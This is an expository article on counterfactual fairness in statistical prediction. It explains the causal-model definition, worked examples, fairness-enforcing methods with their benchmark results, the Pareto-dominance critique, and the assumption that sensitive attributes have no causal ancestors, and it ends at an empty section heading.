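# Counterfactual fairness and the assumption that sensitive attributes have no ancestors

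## Counterfactual fairness: the definition and the causal models behind it

Counterfactual fairness is a standard for the predictions that statistical models make about people, such as how well an applicant will do in a job or how likely a driver is to have an accident. A prediction meets the standard if it would have been the same had the person been of another sex or race, or had differed in some other trait that should not count. Researchers call such a trait a sensitive attribute (or protected attribute) and write it as A. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) named the idea and defined it mathematically in *Counterfactual Fairness*.

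Counterfactual fairness starts from a question any rejected applicant might ask: would the answer have been the same if I were of another sex or race? Derek Mobley took a version of this question to court in 2023, when he sued the software company Workday, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

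Judges and legislators framed discrimination as a hypothetical long before counterfactual fairness did. In Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corp., which Judea Pearl quotes in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a US appeals court wrote that the question in an employment-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. The European directive on sex discrimination at work, which *Fair Enough?* (2023) cites alongside the American case, likewise compares a person's treatment with how somebody else "would be treated". "Everything else" is hard to interpret because a person's race may have shaped their schooling, grades and address, and it is not obvious whether those should stay fixed in the hypothetical or change too. Counterfactual fairness lets them change, and working out how they would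 change requires a model of what influences what.

### Causal graphs and structural equations

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. If a chain of arrows leads from P to Q, P is an ancestor of Q and Q is a descendant of P. A variable with no arrows into it is a root node.

A structural causal model makes the graph quantitative by adding an equation that computes each variable from the variables that point to it, and a probability distribution over background variables U. These are unmeasured inputs that no measured variable influences, and many authors call them noise. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) treats each value of U as a particular person at a particular moment, because once U is set, the equations determine everything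 else about that person.

An intervention on a variable replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting people who already have that value. Suppose wealth makes people both healthier and more likely to own a car. Car owners will then be healthier than average, partly because they are richer, but giving someone a car does not make them richer. An intervention changes only the variable itself and its descendants.

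### Computing a counterfactual in three steps

In a simple example, a test score X follows the equation X = 2A + U, where A is an attribute coded 0 or 1 and U stands for everything else that affects the score. Belonging to group 1 adds two points, perhaps through better schools. One applicant has A = 1 and X = 5. Pearl's procedure for finding what this applicant's score would have been under A = 0 is as follows.

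1. Abduction: infer the background variable from the record. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, the applicant has U = 3.
2. Action: intervene on A, setting it to 0.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the same U. The score becomes 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

A predictor that outputs the score X drops from 5 to 3 when the attribute changes. A predictor that outputs X − 2A gives 5 − 2 = 3 for the actual applicant and 3 − 0 = 3 for the hypothetical one, so its output stays the same.

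Real records seldom determine U this exactly. If luck on the day also affects the score, a score of 5 gives only the sum of U and the luck, so abduction returns a probability distribution over U instead of a single number. Modellers must also decide whether the luck stays the same in the hypothetical world. The usual procedure keeps it unchanged, but *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) redraws it, on the reasoning that a chance event in this world, such as a noisy neighbour disrupting someone's homework, need not happen in the other.

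The example also shows how far this is from the court's question, which changes the attribute and holds the rest of the file fixed.

| Predictor | Actual applicant (A = 1, X = 5) | A set to 0, effects follow (A = 0, X = 3) | Only A changed (A = 0, X = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| X − 2A | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The raw score passes the court's test but fails counterfactual fairness, and the corrected score does the reverse. The corrected score deliberately gives different predictions to two applicants from different groups who both scored 5. The one who scored 5 without the two-point advantage must have U = 5, while the one who had the advantage has U = 3, so they differ in the respect that matters. For this reason, Kusner and colleagues warn in their appendix against comparing people who match only on X.

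The law may treat this differently. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that EU law leaves almost no room to justify direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment based on the attribute itself. Indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage, can be justified. Subtracting two points from everyone in group 1 looks much more like direct discrimination.

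### The definition, term by term

In the notation of Loftus and colleagues, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every set of features x and every attribute value a,

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take.

Ŷ is the prediction, and Y is the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults. The definition places no condition on Y, since the outcome may itself reflect past discrimination. Ŷ(a, U) is the prediction for a person with background U after an intervention that sets A to a. On the left side of the equation, a is the person's actual value, so the intervention changes nothing. On the right side, the intervention sets A to a′.

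The part after the bar, which is the same on both sides, describes the person's actual record, which is the evidence used in the abduction step. X can still differ from x in the hypothetical world. The probabilities reflect the uncertainty about U that remains given the record, plus any randomness in the predictor. For the applicant above, the raw score is 5 with probability 1 on the left side and 3 with probability 1 on the right, so the equation fails. The corrected score is 3 with probability 1 on both sides, so the equation holds.

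Counterfactual fairness does not require a predictor to be accurate. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, remarks that one can build a counterfactually fair predictor by flipping a coin. Silva, one of the four people who proposed the definition, sees it as a filter on the information a predictor may use. The modeller can still look for the most accurate predictor that uses only the permitted information.

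### Stricter and looser versions

The coin also reveals a leniency. Suppose a model tosses one coin for an applicant as she is and a separate coin for her counterfactual self. Her chance of acceptance is one half in both worlds, so the definition holds, yet half the time the two answers differ. A stricter version requires the answers themselves to match with probability 1:

P(Ŷ(a, U) = Ŷ(a′, U) | X = x, A = a) = 1

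Kusner and colleagues considered this version and preferred the other, partly because they doubted that extra, independent randomness is unfair to anybody.

Research on language classifiers also led to the strict requirement. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) wanted models whose output does not change when a tester swaps an irrelevant detail in a text, such as "Mexican food" for "Indian food" in a restaurant review. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) almost everywhere, where X(z) is the input as it would have been had the irrelevant factor taken the value z. Their f takes only X as input, which is a severe limit in the test-score example because any predictor that rises with the score will also rise with A.

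Counterfactual fairness can hold where counterfactual invariance fails. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an extreme case: a variable that copies the attribute if a hidden coin lands heads and reverses it if the coin lands tails. Its distribution is fifty-fifty whatever the attribute, yet changing the attribute reverses the outcome for every individual. They also prove that this difference disappears once one conditions on everything the function reads. Given the full record, a deterministic predictor returns one certain number in the actual world, and the hypothetical distribution can match that only by putting all its weight on the same number. For deterministic predictors, then, counterfactual fairness and counterfactual invariance are equivalent, provided both allow the predictor to read the same inputs. Both express a general idea, which one can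 call prediction stability, that the prediction does not change when the sensitive attribute changes hypothetically.

In a 2022 survey, Plecko and Bareinboim nonetheless argued that matching distributions is too weak to count as fairness towards an individual. Silva replies that cases where the distributions match but the individual predictions differ are contrived, and that both sides of the equation do concern one person's record. Given the result of Fawkes and Evans, Silva's reply seems right for any system that always gives the same answer for the same file, but less so for systems that sample their answers.

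Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) relax this requirement in *When Worlds Collide*. If the model determines the counterfactual exactly, the prediction may shift by at most a tolerance ε. Otherwise, the shift must stay within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example, the predictor X − 1.5A moves from 3.5 to 3, so it passes at ε = 0.5 and fails at ε = 0.4. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) points out that the only meaningful tolerance for a binary classifier is zero. One can instead count how often such a classifier's decisions would reverse. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reports the share of refusals that would become acceptances and the share of acceptances that would become refusals.

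Papers use "counterfactual fairness" for different versions of the definition, so it helps to check which one a paper means. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024), for example, uses the term for the version with a tolerance throughout its theoretical analysis.

### Why equal average effects are not enough

Counterfactuals about individuals are hard to establish. A less demanding requirement is that the average prediction be the same whether A is set to 1 for everyone or to 0 for everyone. A randomised experiment could in principle check that.

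But opposite effects on individuals can cancel in an average. Suppose a lender records a trait T that A does not influence and that half the population has. The lender approves people with T if A = 1 and people without T if A = 0. If everyone's A were set to 1, the half with T would get the loan, and if it were set to 0, the other half would. The average effect of A is therefore zero, even though changing A would change the decision for every person. Loftus and colleagues use a case like this to argue against definitions that rest on averages alone.

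Counterfactual fairness detects the problem if the auditor has a record of T. For someone with T and A = 1, the probability of approval is then 1 in the actual world and 0 in the hypothetical one. If the auditor had no record of T and nothing else revealed it, both probabilities would be one half, and the decisions would violate only the strict version of counterfactual fairness. The case would then be the same as Fawkes and Evans's hidden coin example.

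### Leaving the attribute out: the red car

The most familiar remedy for discrimination, called fairness through unawareness, is to delete the sensitive attribute A from the model's inputs and do nothing more. This can fail because other inputs, such as the raw test score discussed earlier, can carry the effects of A. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, deleting A is what creates the unfairness.

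A car insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people more likely to prefer red cars, X. Members of one racial group, A, are also more likely to prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively and have no more accidents than anyone else. The causal graph is A → X ← U → Y. In linear form, X = αA + βU and Y = γU.

Setting α = 2 and β = γ = 1 gives the same equation as in the test score example, X = 2A + U, with Y = U. Suppose the two groups are the same size and U has variance 1. An insurer who leaves out race and fits a line to X alone gets a slope of Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) = 1/2. This slope is correct, since red cars do predict accidents. But changing A from 0 to 1 raises X by 2, which raises the predicted accident rate by 1 even though the person drives the same way.

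If the insurer includes race, ordinary regression returns X − 2A, which equals U. The coefficient on A cancels the part of the car preference that comes from race, leaving the aggressive driving that the insurer wanted to measure. Silva later wrote that the definition conditions explicitly on A partly to make clear that unawareness was "a silly concept".

Adding A to a regression does not always make its predictions counterfactually fair. It works here because race has no influence on accidents. If the true equation were Y = U + A, the same regression would learn U + A, and its predictions would again change with the attribute.

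### Demographic parity

The other common standard needs no causal model. Demographic parity holds if predictions have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

In practice people often settle for a rough version. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) connects one such version with the 80% rule in American disparate-impact law, under which the protected group's acceptance rate should be at least four fifths of the other group's.

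Parity concerns groups, so it does not determine who within a group benefits. In an example from *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a university can satisfy parity by admitting only those women who faced fewer barriers. Counterfactual fairness instead requires each applicant's chance of admission to be the same as if that applicant had been of the other sex.

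The corrected score X − 2A satisfies both parity and counterfactual fairness in the running example, but Silva shows that parity, which anyone can check from data, cannot replace counterfactual fairness. Suppose each person has two background values, U₁ for the world in which A = 1 and U₀ for the world in which A = 0, with the same distribution but only loosely related. The applicant with a 5 has U₁ = 3 and might have U₀ = 1. The corrected score still has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds, but this applicant's corrected score would fall from 3 to 1 if A changed from 1 to 0. No experiment can distinguish this model from the one with a single U, because nobody ever observes the same person under both values of A. Whether the predictor is counterfactually fair therefore depends on which model we assume.

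Counterfactual fairness does not imply demographic parity either. Suppose A is religion, and a person's region of birth influences it. Intervening on religion does not change where someone was born, so a predictor can use region and remain counterfactually fair even though its average output differs between religions. Loftus and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that anyone who finds such a predictor unfair should treat region as a sensitive attribute too.

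### The no-ancestor assumption

Religion has an ancestor in that example. In the test score and red car examples, the sensitive attribute A had none. Most methods that enforce counterfactual fairness make the no-ancestor assumption, which is that no other variable in the causal graph influences the sensitive attribute.

Assuming that the sensitive attribute A has no ancestors rules out cases like region of birth, where a predictor can satisfy the definition while using something that helped to determine A. It also reduces how much of the causal graph a modeller has to know. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) found in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that, under this assumption, a modeller can achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole graph were known, even when the data don't determine the direction of some arrows.

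## How to build a predictor that does not change

The corrected score X − 2A is fair only because it subtracts exactly the two points that belonging to group 1 adds. Modellers rarely know such a number, so they need methods that either estimate it or do without it. The safest method uses only inputs that the sensitive attribute A cannot influence.

### The non-descendant lemma

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of A. The proof applies Pearl's three steps to a non-descendant W.

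1. Abduction uses the person's actual record, so it gives the same distribution over U on both sides of the definition.
2. The action step changes only the equation for A.
3. The prediction step computes W from its own equation and those of its ancestors. A is not among those ancestors, since otherwise W would be a descendant of A. Hence W(a, u) = W(a′, u) for every value u.

Any function f then gives f(W(a, u)) = f(W(a′, u)), and averaging over the same distribution of U gives the same distribution of predictions.

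The background variables U are also non-descendants of A, because no measured variable influences them. Any function of U is therefore fair. The proof assumes nothing about the ancestors of A, so region of birth can still be an input even when it influences religion.

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The corrected score X − 2A uses a descendant of A and is still fair, because the influence of A cancels out. Kusner and colleagues point out that such cancellation will not happen in general. It has to be designed into the predictor, and most later methods are ways of doing this.

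### Three levels of assumption

How much a modeller can use depends on how much they are willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

Level 1 uses only measured non-descendants of A. The modeller needs to know which variables A can influence, but does not need any equations. Identifying those variables when parts of the graph are uncertain is a separate problem. Race or sex can influence most of what a bank or university records, so there may be nothing left to predict with.

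At Level 2, the modeler assumes that background variables, such as a student's knowledge, influence the measured variables with some randomness. The modeler infers a probability distribution over the background variables from a person's record, and the predictor uses that distribution.

At Level 3, the modeller postulates fully deterministic equations, for instance by assuming that each variable equals a function of its parents plus an error term. Subtracting the function from the variable leaves the error, or residual, which becomes an input to the predictor. The test score example is a Level 3 model, with residual U = X − 2A. This level extracts the most information but requires the strongest assumptions. Even experiments on every variable could not confirm the equations, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. Kusner and colleagues therefore want modellers to treat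 the equations as conjectures, open to revision when new measurements contradict them.

### FairLearning and the law school data

Kusner and colleagues give an algorithm called FairLearning for Levels 2 and 3. It takes training records (A, X, Y) and a causal model, and returns a predictor g.

1. For each person in the training data, draw m values of U from the distribution that the causal model implies for that person's record.
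2. Replace the record with m copies, each carrying one of the drawn values.
3. Fit g to the enlarged data by minimising its error in predicting Y. Its only inputs are U and the measured non-descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer the distribution of U from their record in the same way and report the average prediction over it.

The sensitive attribute is needed in steps 1 and 4, where it helps to infer U, but g never receives it.

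Kusner and colleagues tried this on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. Surveying only law students is a form of selection, which brings complications. They wanted to predict a student's first-year average grade from their entrance exam score (LSAT) and earlier grade-point average (GPA), with race and sex as sensitive attributes. They believed that race and sex bias all three scores, so Level 1 left them with no inputs.

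For Level 2, they assumed that the LSAT, GPA and first-year grade each depend directly on race, sex and a background variable called knowledge, which has a standard normal distribution. For Level 3, they regressed the LSAT and GPA separately on race and sex and used the two residuals as inputs to the predictor. They trained on 80% of the students and measured root mean squared error (RMSE, where lower is better) on the rest.

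| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, GPA | 0.894 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of LSAT and GPA | 0.918 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The loss of accuracy, which Kusner and colleagues describe as small, looks larger next to a predictor that gives everybody the same grade. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Zhang and Guo, 2023) made that comparison on 20,412 students from the same survey, with race as the only sensitive attribute. The constant predictor had an RMSE of 0.952, the full model, which uses every feature, had 0.896, and the fair, knowledge-based predictor had 0.932. The full model improved on the constant predictor by 0.056 and the fair predictor improved on it by 0.020, a little over a third as much.

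To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that their Level 2 model was true. They fitted it to the data, used it to generate students with their actual race and sex and again with altered ones, and compared the predicted grades. The full model's predictions shifted when race changed, and the unaware model's shifted less. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted Level 2 model contained only a weak link from sex to the scores. These results depend on the Level 2 model being right, which the test cannot check.

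Predictions can still change even if the assumed model is true. Ma, Zhang and Guo also treated the Level 2 model as true and measured how far the distribution of predictions moved between counterfactual versions of the students. The constant predictor scored 0, the knowledge-based predictor 4.3 and the unaware model 39.1. The knowledge-based predictor probably scored above 0 because the lemma covers functions of knowledge itself, whereas the working predictor has only an estimate of knowledge. That estimate comes from test scores that race affects, so it can change when they do.

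### Penalising the gap

Discarding every descendant of A loses useful information, so later methods keep them. These methods first generate the record each person would have had under another value of A. They differ in how they use the actual and generated records.

One option is to add a penalty to the training objective. Russell and colleagues did this in the work that introduced the tolerance ε. With a squared gap, as in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, the model h minimises the average over all people of

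ℓ(h(x, a), y) + λ · |h(x, a) − h(x′, a′)|²

where ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss, (x′, a′) is the generated counterfactual record, and λ sets the price of unfairness.

A penalty reduces the gap without closing it. Suppose again that X = 2A + U, that the true outcome is Y = U + A, and that the two groups are the same size. The best unpenalised predictor is X − A, which shifts by 1 when A changes. Minimising squared error plus the penalty reduces this shift to 1/(1 + 4λ), which is 0.2 at λ = 1 and stays above zero for every finite λ.

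The penalty also depends on the quality of the generated records. The usual generator is a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses a person's record into an estimate of U, and a decoder rebuilds the record from U and a chosen value of A. If traces of A leak into U, the decoder produces a poor counterfactual. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) adds a third network that predicts A from U, and trains the encoder to make that prediction fail. Because this does not require listing every value of A, the method also handles continuous attributes such as age or weight. The paper reports significant fairness improvements for discrete and continuous attributes. Its causal graph has no arrow from U to A, so the method treats an inferred U that predicts A as an error.

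Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) present a method called GCFN in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*. It generates the counterfactual values of the mediators (the variables that A may influence) directly from the person's record, without estimating U. They prove that when there is a single mediator and it strictly rises or falls with its background variable, the data narrow a person's counterfactual value to two candidates. The penalty then uses whichever candidate generator makes the predictor look most unfair. If the generators have learned the counterfactual distribution well enough, the penalty provably limits the unfairness.

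GCFN also drops the no-ancestor assumption, so other measured variables may influence A or share hidden common causes with it. Instead, it requires a form of ignorability, meaning that among people with the same values of those variables, A is independent of the mediators they would have under each value of A.

### Symmetric representations

A penalty leaves a gap because the model's input still shows which record is the actual one. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, remove that information by feeding the actual and counterfactual features into a symmetric function, whose output does not depend on the order of its inputs. They then train an ordinary model on that output and U.

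The average is the simplest such function. The applicant with X = 5 has a counterfactual score of 3, so the average is 4. If the applicant had belonged to the other group, the two scores would be swapped and the average would still be 4. Zuo and colleagues prove that any predictor trained on such a representation is exactly counterfactually fair, whatever its parameters, so training requires no penalty.

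In the example, the average equals U + 1, so it adds no information to U. The same is true whenever U and the equations fully determine the features. The practical advantage must therefore come from information in the features that the learned encoder did not capture in U.

That advantage can be large. Zuo and colleagues compared four approaches on the Adult dataset, American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used the same causal model for all four, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The gap is the average change in the prediction when sex changes.

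| Approach | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 81.4% | 0.234 |
| Penalty | 78.8% | 0.087 |
| Symmetric representation | 79.5% | 0.013 |
| Non-descendants only | 76.0% | 0 by construction |

The representation did less well on the law school data. Under one of the two causal models tested, it left a gap of 0.108, compared with 0.134 for the unconstrained model and 0.099 for the penalty. The theorem guarantees a gap of zero only when the causal model is known, and here Zuo and colleagues had to learn it from data.

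### Mixing predictions

One can also leave the model alone and average its outputs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, take any trained predictor φ, fair or not, and report

P(A = a) · φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) · φ(x′, a′)

The predictor averages the predictions for the versions of a person in each group, weighted by each group's share of the population. This average is the same whichever version is the actual person, so the predictor is exactly counterfactually fair if the counterfactual records are correct.

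Zhou and colleagues prove that when φ is the best unconstrained predictor, no counterfactually fair predictor has a lower expected loss than this mixture. They assume that A is independent of U and that, given A, each value of X corresponds to exactly one value of U. For squared error, the argument is short. The record determines U, so a predictor that gives the same answer in both worlds must be a function of U alone. The best such function is the average outcome among people with the same U. Because A is independent of U, each group's share of those people equals its share of the whole population, and weighting the groups' average outcomes by those shares gives the formula above.

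The no-ancestor assumption matters here because it makes A and U independent. If some part of U influenced A, the mixture would still be fair, since its weights are the same in both worlds. But it might no longer be the most accurate fair predictor, because the group shares would vary with U.

The same reasoning puts a price on fairness. For squared error and an attribute coded 0 or 1, the unavoidable increase in expected loss is

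Var(A) · E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²]

With Y = U + A and two groups of equal size, Var(A) is 1/4 and the difference inside the square is 1, so the mean squared error increases by 0.25. For the applicant with A = 1 and X = 5, the best unconstrained prediction, X − A, is 4. It would be 3 if A were 0, and the fair prediction is the average, 3.5. In the red car example, race has no effect on accidents once aggressiveness is fixed, so the error does not increase.

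Zhou and colleagues also bound the effect of imperfect counterfactuals. If the generated records are off by at most ε, and φ changes by at most L for each unit change in its input, the average gap is at most Lε. In simulations with the true counterfactuals, mixing had a lower error than predicting from U alone or from a symmetric representation, and all three methods were exactly fair. In a simulated version of the law school data, mixing did better on both error and fairness after extra training on the generated records.

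*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the definition from single predictions to prediction sets, which give a range of plausible answers.

### Learning without a given graph

Mistakes in the causal model carry over to all these methods. Ma, Zhang and Guo illustrate this with a chain in which race influences education, education influences salary, and salary influences what car someone buys. A modeller who wants to predict salary might mistakenly reverse the last arrow, so that the car influences salary. In that graph the car is not a descendant of race, so the non-descendant lemma appears to permit it as an input, and race enters the prediction through the car.

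Their method, CLAIRE, needs only the records, not a causal graph. An encoder compresses each person's features and outcome into a summary, and a penalty makes the summary independent of the sensitive attribute. A decoder then rebuilds the record with a different value of the attribute to produce the counterfactual. Finally, CLAIRE trains a predictor on a representation that should be similar for the actual and the counterfactual features. A further penalty discourages reliance on variables whose relation to the outcome differs between groups. This penalty should exclude the car, for example.

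Two assumptions replace the graph. The first is that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every group. The second, which Ma, Zhang and Guo state outright, is that the sensitive attribute has no ancestors. CLAIRE relies on this second assumption when it treats every statistical association with the attribute as an effect of the attribute. If region of birth influenced religion, the encoder would have to remove information about region as well, even though region is not a descendant of religion and is a permitted input.

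On the law school data, CLAIRE had an RMSE of about 0.91, better than the knowledge-based predictor's 0.932, with nearly the same measured fairness. On the Adult data, with race as the sensitive attribute, it classified 78% of people correctly. A predictor built on unobserved variables and non-descendants classified 74.5% correctly, the same as giving everyone the more common answer. Ma, Zhang and Guo scored fairness on both datasets against causal models from earlier papers, so the evidence that CLAIRE succeeds "without a graph" still depends on those models. They accept that counterfactual fairness is in principle impossible without any causal model.

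### Decisions over time

A single prediction is the simplest case. In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of decisions about the same person and learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that maximises total reward. Each decision affects the person's later state, so any effect of A can accumulate.

*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* prepares the data before any learning begins. The data are records of people's attributes, states, actions and rewards over time. Suppose a patient's pain score is at the 70th percentile for her group. The method uses the 70th percentile of the other group as her counterfactual score, and repeats this each week, accounting for earlier scores and actions. It then replaces her state with a list of her scores under every value of the attribute, and her reward with a weighted average of her rewards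 under those values. A standard learning algorithm then learns a policy from the prepared data.

Matching percentiles is correct if each score depends on a single background variable and strictly increases with it, so that people keep their rank when the attribute changes. The model also assumes that no measured variable influences the attribute.

The method's developers applied it to PowerED, a study in which a program chose each week whether a patient at risk of misusing opioids would get a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. The data cover 207 patients over 12 weeks. With a policy that used every variable, changing a patient's ethnicity would have changed 46% of the decisions. Leaving ethnicity out reduced this to 17%, and the new method reduced it to 10%. For sex, leaving the attribute out worked slightly better than the new method (6% against 9%), possibly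 because sex had little to do with the pain scores and the new method added estimation errors.

These percentages rely on the method's own estimates of the counterfactuals. The study also provides little evidence about how much fairness reduces reward, since even a policy that chose calls at random earned almost as much reward as the best one, and the differences in reward were smaller than the variation between runs.

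The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Inputs | Output | Main assumption | Can A have ancestors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairLearning | Records, causal model | Predictor using U and non-descendants | The causal model is correct | Yes, but none in the law school model |
| Adversarial penalty (Grari and colleagues) | Records, causal graph | Predictor with a reduced gap | U is independent of A | No |
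| GCFN | Records, list of mediators | Predictor with a reduced gap | Ignorability given the other measured variables | Yes |
| Symmetric representation | Records, causal model | Features for any predictor | The causal model is correct | Yes, but none in the experiments |
| Mixing | Trained predictor, counterfactual generator | Averaged prediction | U is independent of A, and X reveals U | No |
| CLAIRE | Records only | Predictor on a learned representation | Direct causes of Y act alike in every group | No |
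| Percentile matching | Records over time | Policy | People keep their rank | No measured ones |

### What it costs

Zhou and colleagues' formula gives the increase in prediction error from requiring counterfactual fairness. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) study what happens when an institution acts on a counterfactually fair rule, and reach a much harsher conclusion. In their main example, a college can admit a fixed share of its applicants and knows each applicant's race and test score. The stakeholders all want more graduates, but they give different non-negative weights to admitting students from an underrepresented group.

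A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy within the same budget that every stakeholder strictly prefers. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that counterfactually fair policies are almost always strongly Pareto dominated, as are policies that block the attribute's influence along only some causal paths.

The theorem has three main conditions.

- The stakeholders agree on whether admitting a given applicant is worthwhile at all, and on how to rank applicants within each group. They may disagree about how to compare applicants across groups.
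- The value of admitting an applicant varies continuously, without clumps of applicants who have exactly the same value. This must also hold jointly for the values of a person's actual and counterfactual records.
- The result holds for "almost every" distribution of applicants in a precise mathematical sense. Exceptions exist, but they are as rare as hitting one exact point when picking a number at random.

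Since the stakeholders agree on the ranking within each group, any policy that is not dominated must set a cutoff for each group, admitting everyone above it and nobody below. An applicant just above her group's cutoff is therefore certain of a place. But if her test score does not fully reveal her background, her counterfactual score could fall anywhere in a range that may extend below the other group's cutoff. If it does, her counterfactual chance of admission is less than 1, so the policy is not counterfactually fair.

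In the college example, the only fair policy is a lottery. Suppose the highest chance of admission that any applicant has is 70%. Counterfactual fairness requires that this applicant's chance, averaged over the scores she might have had in the other group, also be 70%. Since no one's chance is higher, each of those scores must give a 70% chance. If she might have had any score, then everyone in the other group has a 70% chance. The remaining applicants in her own group must also have a 70% chance, because their chances must equal the average over the scores they might have had in the other group. Test scores therefore have no effect on admission.

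Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants and found that the lottery produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had. Adding a variable that race does not influence, such as age, would not help much, because the college could then select only on age. The researchers recommend that institutions define an objective that covers their goals, including diversity, and choose the policy with the best expected results. They admit that this requires estimating the effects of decisions and agreeing on what people value, both of which are hard.

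Defenders of counterfactual fairness can reply that the theorem ignores any injustice in graduation outcomes. Kusner and colleagues designed their definition for outcomes that already contain injustice. In their example, prejudiced employers turn down members of one group, who then default on loans more often. The lender wants to predict default, but a rule that predicts it perfectly penalizes borrowers for the employers' prejudice. A defender can argue that graduation rates reflect injustice in the same way. This reply is incomplete, because the lottery also admitted fewer students from the underrepresented group, and bias in the graduation data does not explain that.

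Defenders can also reject the list of stakeholders. Every stakeholder on it judges a policy by adding up the value of the people admitted. The list excludes anyone who thinks each applicant is owed the same treatment they would have had in another group, whatever the total. "Everyone would prefer another policy" therefore refers only to people who judge policies by that total.

The most technical reply is that no lottery is needed if changing race shifts every score by a fixed amount. In the test-score example, the college could admit members of group 1 who score above 6 and members of group 0 who score above 4. Each applicant would get the same decision in either group, and scores would still count. The dominance theorem would not apply either, because it requires joint variation in an applicant's actual and counterfactual scores, and here one score determines the other exactly.

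Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. Their doubt also matters for Level 3 residuals, the optimality proof for mixing, and percentile matching, which all assume that a person's record determines their counterfactual record exactly. If this assumption holds for a single score, a college can be counterfactually fair without a lottery. Otherwise, the theorem applies, and the guarantees for those methods no longer follow.

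## What the no-ancestor assumption says and what follows from it

CLAIRE, percentile matching and the proof that mixing gives the most accurate fair predictor all rely on the assumption that the sensitive attribute A has no ancestors. Papers state this assumption in ways that sound alike but make three different claims.

- No measured cause: no recorded variable has an arrow into A, so A is a root node.
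- No hidden common cause: no unmeasured variable influences both A and another variable. In the equations, the background variable that determines A is independent of all the others.
- Ancestral closure: A may have ancestors, but each of them also counts as sensitive.

Suppose region of birth influences both religion and income, and religion is the sensitive attribute. If the dataset has a column for region, religion has a measured cause. Deleting the column makes religion a root node among the remaining variables, but region is then a hidden common cause of religion and income. The modeller can instead make the set of sensitive attributes ancestrally closed by declaring region sensitive too, provided religion has no other ancestors and region has none. Ancestral closure therefore depends on the modeller's decision as well as on the causal facts.

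The literature often conflates the claims. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, call A "ancestrally closed" when it has neither a measured cause nor a hidden common cause. Kusner and colleagues use the phrase when choosing which attributes count as sensitive. They say that if race is sensitive and a mother's race influences her child's, then the mother's race should be sensitive too. Whether counterfactual fairness requires this is disputed. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, know of no causal model with an arrow into A, and infer that A is independent of the background variables. That inference also requires that there are no hidden common causes, which a missing arrow does not establish.

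### Why sex at birth is the best case

The usual argument for the assumption is that people have their sex and race from birth, so their grades or salaries cannot have influenced either. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, accept the assumption on similar grounds, saying that other variables in a model typically do not cause the sensitive attribute. But this argument does not rule out common causes from before birth, such as the circumstances of a person's parents.

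Sex at birth comes closest to meeting both conditions. Whether a child is a boy or a girl has little to do with the family's income, education or neighbourhood. Fawkes and colleagues therefore compare the population of a whole country to a large trial in which sex is assigned at random, though they regard this as an approximation.

They reject the comparison for race. In the United States and many other countries, a child's race is correlated with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything researchers measure later. Counting the parents' race as sensitive does not solve this, because it was correlated with the same circumstances a generation earlier. The drawn graph can therefore satisfy ancestral closure while hidden common causes remain.

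### Deriving ignorability

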